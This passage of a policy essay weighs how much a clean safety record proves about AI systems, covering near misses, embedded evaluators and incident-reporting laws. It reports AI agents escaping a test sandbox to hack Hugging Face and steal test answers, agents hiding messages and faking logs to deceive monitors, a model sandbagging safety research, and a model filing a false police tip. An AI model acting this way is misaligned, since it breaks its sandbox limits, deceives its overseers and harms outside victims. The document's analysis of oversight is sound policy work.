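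Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley showed in experiments that people tend to make this mistake (*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, 2008). Participants rated the manager of an unmanned spacecraft mission much more favourably when the mission had succeeded only by luck than when it had failed, although the manager's decisions were the same. In another task, people who learned that earlier missions had survived a hazard were more willing to run the same risk, even though the odds had not changed.

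In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into outside accounts during its exercise, then realised that they were real and stopped. Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, and in most of these runs it continued the attack. The company concluded that the model's decision to stop may have been lucky. Someone who read only the original transcript could easily have concluded that the model's good judgement had worked as a safeguard.

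After a near miss, a developer can do what NASA could not do with a shuttle and rerun a similar situation many times to find out how close it came to disaster. The reruns cost little and don't touch a real target, and the rate of harm across them is far better evidence than the one outcome that occurred. In Philadelphia, the equivalent would be to ask how many invented tips a police website's filter would let through. The filter belonged to the police, so Anthropic can't take credit for it or count on the next website having one.

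### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of the evidence on these incidents comes from a company investigating its own products, but in September Anthropic said it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four break-ins independently. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with its investigators. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed.

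On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

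Embedded evaluators can make detection more likely even before they find anything themselves, because staff who expect an outsider to read their files have a reason to read them first. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident because it was gathering transcripts for METR. Evaluators can also ask for transcripts that the company did not think to search. Anthropic's first review went wrong because it missed such transcripts.

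How much an evaluator's silence shows depends on the terms of its agreement with the developer. If an evaluator with free access to Anthropic's transcripts looks for break-ins and reports none, that is real evidence that there were few or none. If an assessor at OpenAI reports no sabotage, readers need to know whether the agreed scope included sabotage. An assessor that has published nothing for two months may have found no problems, or may have found one and agreed to delay publication.

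## Frontier AI incident-reporting laws and their first months

Most of what outsiders know about the 2026 break-ins comes from companies that chose to publish it. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report certain incidents. The European Union has a similar requirement, and New York's starts in January 2027. A clean record with these regulators would be good evidence of safety if the laws covered the failures that matter and the public found out about the reports.

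California's law got its first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. A state official later said the incident was not serious enough for the law to require a report.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and both put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act has its own duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

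| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | "Critical safety incident" | The same, with the same definition | "Serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
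| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | Reports exempt from public records law | No duty to publish reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Penalties possible from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |

The California penalties and the date of the first summary come from the law firm Fisher Phillips. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the New York fines, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) covers that state's deadline and secrecy rule. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident, according to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A developer therefore can't miss the deadline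 for an incident it never discovers, as is also true for makers of medical devices.

California and New York recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
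- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is hurt. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) objects that a law triggered mainly by disasters gives governments little information they wouldn't have anyway. If a model helped to kill 50 people, the incident would almost certainly be detected without any reporting law. The law adds more when only the developer could trace the cause of an injury, or when a model deceives its developer and nobody else knows.

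The EU's definition covers less extreme harm. A single death counts, as do serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and covers serious cybersecurity breaches. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and developers ran several of the 2026 tests on models they had not yet released.

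### The Hugging Face hack

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. They escaped through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to steal the answers to the test. KQED, a public broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later.

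On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but less certain conclusion in July. Only the fourth category could apply, because nobody was hurt. They thought the hack arguably fell outside a test designed to provoke deception, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. But nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the hack had caused no injuries and little financial loss.

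Evidence of deception came out after Snow spoke. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an investigation of the episode. Mission Local reports that they found agents leaving one another secret messages and faking parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. It is still arguable whether it also demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, but the case for a report was clearly stronger in September than in July. Cal OES nevertheless told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

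The developer first decides whether an incident meets the definition, and it holds most of the facts. New York City's employers are in the same position when they decide whether their software needs a bias audit. Arnold and Llerena point out that, without the information a report is meant to provide, it may be impossible to tell whether a model deceived anyone.

### The other incidents of 2026

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins soon after OpenAI did. None of them triggered California's law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so they lack the deception required by the fourth category. When Claude submitted a false murder tip in Philadelphia, it misled the police, not Anthropic, and the tip injured nobody.

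The model that quietly did worse work on OpenAI's safety research comes closer to being a reportable incident, because it misled its developer. But a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that bad work is not an attempt to subvert controls, and that lower quality in some research does not show that a catastrophe is more likely.

New York's definition would give the same answers, but the RAISE Act did not yet apply. The EU's definition might give different ones. One Claude model downloaded a company's user data and deleted records, which could count as harm to property or a breach of data protection law. The Hugging Face hack could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code of practice. Both answers depend partly on where the victims were and whether the model was already on the EU market.

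California's vetoed SB 1047 might have covered more than SB 53 does. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have applied to the Hugging Face hack. He was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in saying so. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now also wants SB 53 strengthened.

### A year without a penalty

A large developer might reach 1 January 2027, the end of SB 53's first year, without a penalty and cite this as evidence that its models are safe.

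The developer may have had no incidents, or many that fell below the reporting threshold. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, the company admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In the state's view, OpenAI did not have to report the best known of these incidents. If a developer can lose control of its agents dozens of times without having to report any of the incidents, the absence of a penalty is hardly any evidence that it can control its models.

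The developer may have reported an incident confidentially. SB 53 penalises developers for failing to report an incident, publish a safety framework or follow it, but not for the incident itself. A developer whose model injured someone could report it on time, follow its framework and face no penalty under the law. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires only that the report give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. California can share the report with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but public records law does not give anyone else a right to see it.

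Companies may report more if their reports are kept secret, and secrecy protects details that could help hackers. But it also creates something like the null compliance that researchers found in New York City. Outsiders can't tell whether the law required a report or whether the developer filed one.

Cal OES's first yearly summary will help only a little, because it will not show which developers had incidents. If it lists no incidents, the definition may have been too narrow. A developer could reduce the doubt by stating publicly that it had filed no reports. Since SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about compliance, that would be better evidence than silence, but it would cover only incidents the developer had found and judged reportable.

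The developer may also have broken the law by not reporting an incident. Members of the public can use Cal OES's reporting portal, but evidence that a model deceived its developer is usually in the developer's own logs. The most likely source is an employee who has seen them, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of workers whom the law protects. The fine is also small. A company needs $500 million in revenue to count as large, and at that size $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's 3% would be 15 times as much.

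Finally, an investigation may still be open, or may never have been announced. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. No penalty appears to have followed by early December. The Attorney General may have agreed with OpenAI, never looked into the allegation, or not finished investigating.

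A year without a penalty is weak evidence even of compliance, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that a developer has broken SB 53. There is a 30% chance that the Attorney General finds out within the year, a 50% chance that he then uses SB 53 instead of another law, and a 20% chance that he then obtains a penalty before the year ends. The chance of an SB 53 penalty that year is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3%. If a compliant developer would never be penalized, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.97, or about 1.03, and the absence of a penalty would raise a 50% belief that the developer had complied to 50.8%.

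### California's case against OpenAI

The second of those steps matters because Attorney General Rob Bonta has sued OpenAI under other laws. His office announced an investigation of the Hugging Face hack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. It filed suit on 16 November, four months after the hack became public. The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances, but not SB 53. If the state wins on those grounds, OpenAI could pay civil penalties and still have no recorded violation of SB 53.

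Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions. He also says the company stonewalled his subpoenas, providing little more than public information and redacted messages about selected incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

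OpenAI's point about other labs is a fair reason not to infer much from who gets sued. The company was an obvious target because the victim of its hack noticed and spoke up. A rival with just as many escapes and equally weak controls could have a better record if none of those escapes reached a company that was watching.

The suit shows that a state can act on an incident its reporting law doesn't cover, but also that the state relied heavily on others to find out about it. According to the complaint, even OpenAI said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards.

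### Who is there to check

California's regulators have released little about how SB 53 is working. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Cal OES had published no count of incident reports by early December, and its first summary was not yet due. No SB 53 penalty appears to be public either.

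The law gives the state one source of information that doesn't depend on an incident. Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. Those summaries could cover unreleased models like the one in the Hugging Face hack, but they are confidential and cover only risks the developer has assessed.

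Reading such material and taking a developer to court both require specialists. The OpenAI complaint names eight state lawyers besides Bonta, a large team for one case. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

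New York will also charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering their disclosures, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A funded office is more likely to find violations, but this office had only one full-time employee in September and will need time to do so.

The EU AI Office is larger, with more than 125 staff in 2025, though only some of them work on the safety of general-purpose models. Developers have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them until August 2026. Models that were on the market before the duties began do not have to comply until August 2027. No fine under these rules appears to have become public by early December 2026, but four months is too short for the absence of fines to be evidence of much.

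### Proposals to expand or replace the state laws

On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom's office published recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They are not yet law, but they would expand incident reporting, require independent testing during training as well as deployment, and let the state order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. Outside testers could find failures that a developer had missed or decided not to report, so a developer's clean record would be stronger evidence of safety.

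*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, defends SB 53 as a first step. It says the law lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives government a way to verify their claims. It adds that California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the matter, including Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI.

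The federal government could weaken the state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. A comprehensive federal bill, which OpenAI and Anthropic support, was still before Congress in mid-November 2026. New York's office can also accept reports made under federal rules instead of reports made under its own, according to the law firm Davis Polk. If a federal law ended state enforcement, the number of state penalties would stay at zero regardless of what developers did.

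### Incident databases built from the news

Two public collections of AI incidents do not use the narrow legal definitions, so they can include incidents that caused fewer than 50 deaths or that involve a company that does not admit the law applies to it. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of harm and near-harm from AI. Most are news articles submitted by the public, and editors group those about the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically scans the news for AI incidents and hazards.

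Both work well for events that are visible and newsworthy, such as a robotaxi crash or a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice. The Hugging Face hack was easy to find in the news within days, though the law did not require a report. Journalists also uncover incidents that companies have not disclosed. In September 2026, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, according to Mission Local. But a search of news-based records in June would have found nothing connecting OpenAI to it.

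The false tip in Philadelphia could not have appeared in either collection before Anthropic disclosed it in October. Most of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control were probably not public either. If the press had covered ten of them, a complete collection of news stories would have included at most an eighth of the incidents the company knew about.

Coverage also depends on who is involved. Reporters write more about ChatGPT than about a hiring vendor in a small country, so finding no reports of an obvious fault is much stronger evidence that ChatGPT lacks the fault than that the vendor's tool does. Like the FDA's device database, neither collection can be used to calculate rates of harm, because neither records how often people used each system.

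Combining a news-based collection with official reports would catch more incidents than either alone, since confidential reports can include injuries that no newspaper traced to AI, and newspapers can cover hacks that nobody was legally required to report. But if a model escapes from a test and harms nobody, the incident will appear in neither source unless the developer discloses it.

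## The argument that regulation should wait for demonstrated harm

Lawmakers use clean records too, usually to judge a whole technology. They argue that if AI has not yet done serious harm, new rules should wait until it has.

In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren and seven other members of Congress urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to reject SB 1047, the AI safety bill he later vetoed. They wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons. Newsom wrote in his veto that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, similarly called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem that really doesn't exist". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collected these statements to criticise them.

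The members of Congress could safely say that no model had helped to kill thousands of people, because everyone would have noticed. A few years without such a catastrophe are still weak evidence about the next few. Almost nobody would notice a biased hiring tool, so Helberg could have made the same observation even if such tools were common.

### The case for waiting

The best-known version of the argument comes from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. In *Permissionless Innovation*, a Mercatus Center book, Thierer argues that unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will do serious harm, people should generally be free to try new technologies, and society can deal with any problems later. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he defines as the belief that governments should hold back inventions until their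 developers prove they will cause no harm. The R Street Institute's *Bucking the ‘mother, may I?’ mentality* places the burden of proof on those who want precautionary rules.

No developer could meet the precautionary standard as Thierer defines it. By the rule of three, a billion harmless uses are still consistent with a risk of 3 in a billion per use, and critics can always think of another harm to rule out. Few real laws demand so much. But legislators who want to prevent harms that nobody has seen need some way to choose among them, because almost anything might happen. Casper and colleagues quote a test from Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz: governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand how much more risk AI poses than ordinary computer systems.

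Rules can also do harm that nobody reports. The Mercatus Center's *Soft Law* warns that rules aimed at hypothetical worst cases often prevent useful inventions, with serious consequences that nobody sees. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic tool may complain or sue, but if a rule delays a good tool and a patient dies as a result, nobody can identify that patient. The absence of reported deaths from a regulator's rules is therefore weak evidence that the rules are safe, just as a clean record is weak evidence that a vendor's hiring tool is safe.

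Opponents of new rules also argue that existing law already covers the harms that do occur. Thierer (2025), in *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, listed civil rights law, consumer protection, product recalls and liability for defects, among others. He cited a joint statement by the heads of four federal agencies under President Biden that noted their existing authority over automated systems. He said that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in less than five months, and that someone starting a company in a dorm room could face hundreds of different definitions and requirements. He asked Congress for a "learning period moratorium" on state AI rules.

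People outside government also find harm without any new law. Hugging Face detected the break-in by OpenAI's agents, Reuters linked the agents to an earlier hijacking, and researchers in Michigan found that Epic's sepsis model missed two in three patients with sepsis. Competitors have reason to look for faults in each other's products.

Similar arguments continued in 2026. In *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem*, Bolt (2026) argued for basing policy on practical effects instead of predictions. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. After the November elections, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw an opening for light-touch regulation because a president who favoured it could veto anything heavier.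 In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argued that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models.

### Existing law needs someone to enforce it

Thierer is right that many existing laws apply to AI, but someone has to detect violations. About four months after Thierer testified, the EEOC, one of the four agencies in the joint statement, told its staff to close disparate-impact charges, although Title VII stayed in force.

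In *Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (September 2025), Thierer asked Congress to override state rules that require AI audits or impact assessments to prevent discrimination. States could still punish harmful uses afterwards under their general laws. That approach suits harms people notice, such as car crashes. With a hiring tool, however, the state would lose the audit's table of pass rates, which could show whether the tool discriminated. Thierer would allow federal rules of this kind, so Congress could still choose to require audits.

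At the May hearing, Democrats replied that failing to police large technology companies had already led to demonstrable harm with little accountability, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* (2025). Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare stretching old laws to cover new technology to the shortcuts programmers take to finish software on time. Each shortcut is reasonable at the time, but together they make every later change harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to set up a new expert agency.

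### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they object that companies hold much of it and don't have to share it. For example, when Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, the assistant sometimes deceived and threatened users. Microsoft worked on the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it.

Some companies may avoid creating evidence of harm at all. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice that an engineer's email about a design fault can help an opposing lawyer win a case. They conclude that companies will tend not to document dangers unless the law requires it. New York employers have the same reason not to commission a bias audit.

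Researchers also study what is easy to measure. A developer can train a language model not to make openly hostile remarks about a group and can easily test whether the training worked. The same model may still describe members of that group differently in subtler ways that fewer tests would detect.

Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor testifying on tobacco told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it is weak evidence about AI because it leaves out scares that came to nothing. Their other examples, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change, all turned out to be real dangers.

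*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. If researchers need three years to establish a harm and legislators need two more to pass a law, people suffer the harm for five years.

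The report recommends no policy, and some of its examples favour waiting. Laws with thresholds based on the computing used in training, such as California's, may miss models they should cover, because developers can now make models more capable by using more computing when the model answers. Another example supports both sides. Researchers trained language models to sound warmer, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice but hardly changed their scores on standard tests. Some harms may therefore appear only in use, which is a reason both to let people use a product and to monitor what happens when they do.

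The same authors point out that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace. Some decisions are also irreversible. A state can order employers to stop using a biased hiring tool, but once a developer publishes a model's weights for download, nobody can recall the copies. Proof of harm would then come too late to withdraw the model.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI similarly warned in July 2026 that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This support is not fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and chaired the *International AI Safety Report*.

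By September 2026 there was more evidence of harm from AI than in 2024. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* cited that year's cyberattacks by AI agents. These attacks prove that AI can act dangerously against instructions, but nobody is known to have died in them, so they would not satisfy someone who wants proof of mass casualties.

### How likely harm is, and how much proof to require

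People on both sides often confuse how likely serious harm is, given that so little has been found, with how likely it must be before a government should act.

Helberg took a lack of evidence to mean that there was little discrimination. Treating poor detection as a sign of danger is equally mistaken. If nobody was looking, a clean record should not change the estimated probability of harm.

Thierer's default concerns the proof required, because it determines what happens when nobody knows how likely harm is. Neil Richards, testifying in the House in September 2025, drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that it would be reckless for Congress to block state laws now, while AI's harms and benefits are still unclear. Thierer wants states to justify regulating, while Richards wants Congress to justify stopping them, and a clean record can't show which of them is right.

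In an interview with the Manhattan Institute, Thierer gave dangerous side effects of a new drug as an example of a compelling case for intervention. But people can often make that case because the law requires companies to test drugs before selling them. Without compulsory trials, a dangerous drug could reach pharmacies with no record of harm and stay there until enough patients had been hurt to reveal the danger. Thierer's standard of proof is therefore easier to meet when someone has to collect the evidence.

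### Two people who agree on 2%

Suppose a new AI tool for hospitals has a 2% chance of containing a hidden fault that would kill 1,000 people. A rule requiring another year of tests would remove the risk, but the tool would have saved 40 lives in that year. Ana and Ben accept all these figures, including the 2%, which already reflects the tool's clean record.

Ben counts every death equally. The rule would prevent 20 deaths on average (2% of 1,000), but the delay would leave 40 people unsaved, so Ben opposes it. Ana thinks it is three times as bad for a product to kill someone as for a delay to leave someone unsaved. To her, preventing those 20 deaths is worth as much as saving 60 lives, so she supports the rule. Ben would support it if the chance of a fault were above 4% (40/1,000), while Ana's threshold is 1.3% (40/3,000).

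Neither has misread the evidence, so reviewing the clean record again won't make them agree, but new evidence might. Suppose hospitals first try the tool in a small pilot and must report anything odd. Suppose also that a faulty tool would have a 50% chance of producing a warning sign, and a sound tool a 5% chance.

| Result | Chance of a fault | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pilot | 2% | For the rule | Against |
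| Pilot, no warning sign | 1.1% | Against | Against |
| Pilot, warning sign | 17% | For the rule | For the rule |

Ana and Ben now agree whatever the pilot finds, although neither has changed their values. Both also gain from the pilot, provided the fault can't kill anyone while it runs. The pilot lowers the expected toll from 20 deaths under Ben's policy of no rule to about 12, with 10 from faults that gave no warning and 2.4 from delays after warnings. Ana would have imposed the rule, which would have led to 40 deaths, and gains the same amount from the pilot on Ana's own scale. Both should therefore want the pilot as long as running it causes no more than seven deaths.

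If hospitals ignored the duty to report, a faulty tool would be no more likely than a sound one to produce a warning. The chance of a fault would then stay at 2%, and the two would still disagree.

### Rules that mainly produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose something like the pilot for AI as a whole. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone a ban, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

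They list 15 aims for such rules, including that developers register their most advanced models, report serious incidents, commission independent risk assessments and disclose whether they protect outside researchers who test their systems. By their count, the United States fully met only one aim in February 2025, because it had a government institute to study AI. Since then California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

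Some advocates of evidence-based policy want similar measures. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in 2024 that governments should have strong evidence of the risks before adopting "highly committal policy", but they too called for a registry and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues complain that the article gave regulators no specific role in either, and that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Even Thierer told Congress in September 2025 that it could consider federal transparency requirements or liability rules.

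Process rules still cost money to follow. Thierer quotes the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful", because large companies can afford it and small ones can't. Brookings' *Safeguarding innovation and trade secrets in American AI leadership*, a UCLA professor's testimony, warns that overly broad reporting rules would make economic espionage easier. Others fear that the reports will later be used to justify bans.

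Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to carry out the most burdensome measures, such as risk assessments. They propose giving regulators the full documents and the public a redacted version, which partly addresses the worry about trade secrets, although regulators can be hacked too. They argue that if reports led to bans, it would be because the evidence had persuaded lawmakers. The point about existing promises is convincing for OpenAI or Anthropic but not for a company with ten employees, so it seems sensible to exempt small developers from the heaviest duties, as California does.

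Evasion is a more serious problem. Employers in New York City decide for themselves whether their software needs an audit, and California's incident law did not cover the Hugging Face hack, according to a state official. A reporting law with gaps like these can be worse than none if legislators later treat the shortage of reports as evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues suggest letting courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, so that a company with sparse documentation would look careless. That could help after someone sues, but unnoticed harms won't lead to lawsuits.

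### What better data could settle

Data could settle much of the argument about existing law. Investigators could plant known violations, as New York's auditors did with test complaints, and count how many an agency finds. They could also check whether reporting laws uncover incidents that journalists and researchers missed.

The harm that rules cause is harder to measure, because nobody can count the products that companies never built. Researchers could compare how soon companies release similar products in places with and without a given rule. But the comparison would miss any effect on companies that follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, which Thierer says national companies will have to do.

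Data may not settle the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe in time to be useful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most work people can do) are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against. If they are right, Ana and Ben could not meaningfully have agreed on 2% for such a risk. Even if they refused to name a probability, they would still have to decide whether to wait or act, and they would face the consequences of that decision.

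Ana and Ben could not determine from any data whether a death from a faulty product is worse than a death from delay. *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI. Incident reports could show how many bad things happen and to whom, but not whether people who never use ChatGPT should have to bear some of the risk so that others can use it.

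## What the cases share, where they differ, and how detection can be measured

The absence of complaints from a million applicants is almost no evidence that a hiring tool is fair, although a million uses without a known injury can be strong evidence that a driverless car is safe. The table compares four kinds of AI system on the factors that explain this difference.

| | Hiring tools | Medical devices | Automated driving | Frontier models |
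|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the affected person see the harm? | Hardly ever | An injury, yes; a missed diagnosis, often not | Yes | Bad advice, sometimes; a hidden backdoor, no |
| Must anyone report it? | No, though some New York employers must publish audits | Manufacturers and hospitals, once they learn of it | Companies that NHTSA names | Developers, for a narrow set of incidents |
| Do outsiders know the exposure? | No | Rarely | For Waymo, yes; for most others, no | No, though developers do |
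| Does anyone independent look for harm? | Researchers and state auditors, occasionally | Researchers, for a few products | NHTSA, insurers' researchers, police and the press | Evaluators, on terms agreed with the developer |
| Has anyone measured the detection probability? | For one stage and one small review | Crudely, from recalls | Not directly, but police and news reports provide a check | Only on a handful of known incidents |

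Detection of biased hiring tools fails at the first stage, because applicants don't notice the harm. With medical devices, people notice the obvious failures but often don't report them, while missed diagnoses and drift go unnoticed. Frontier developers hold transcripts of much of what their models do, but someone has to search the right ones, and the public depends on the developers to publish what they find.

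Driving has few of these problems, apart from late or incomplete reporting, as with Tesla and Cruise. Waymo's record is such good evidence partly because the company publishes its mileage, and partly because other people would know about a bad crash even if Waymo didn't report it. The legal duty to report crashes isn't enough by itself, since makers of medical devices and driver assistance systems have similar duties.

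The cases differ more by kind of harm than by industry. If a robotaxi service kept passengers in poorer districts waiting longer, none of them could tell from one late car, so the company's clean record on that point would be weak evidence, just as a hiring vendor's is.

Nobody has measured the whole chain from harm to public knowledge for any of the four cases. Tax authorities, epidemiologists and economists have had the same problem with tax evasion, disease and fraud, and several of their methods would work for AI.

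### Test complaints and second reviews

Testers can measure detection by submitting cases whose answers they already know. New York's auditors used test calls this way to measure how often a complaint reaches the right agency. Testers can also plant a faulty bias audit among real ones, or add a transcript of a known break-in to those a monitor reads. Each test measures only the stages it passes through, so the calls could not show how many applicants ever think of complaining. Testers can also plant only the faults they can imagine, and staff who expect a test may work harder than usual.

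Detection can be measured by reviewing real cases a second time. The Comptroller's auditors reread the 32 companies' bias audits, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, did something similar in 1976. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) describes how the IRS first audited a set of tax returns in the usual way. Other examiners then rechecked some of them using records that the first examiners did not have, and found considerable further evasion. The IRS relied largely on these results to work out how far to scale up the evasion its audits detected. The multipliers ranged from 1, for categories in which examiners found all the evasion, to 3.28, for a category in which they found about 30% of it.

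The second reviewer can be wrong too. In a more recent IRS pilot, two groups of examiners separately reviewed the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million. The Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the two groups generally identified different potential problems. Treating either group's list as the truth would make the other group look very inaccurate, although each had probably found real problems that the other missed.

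### Linking records

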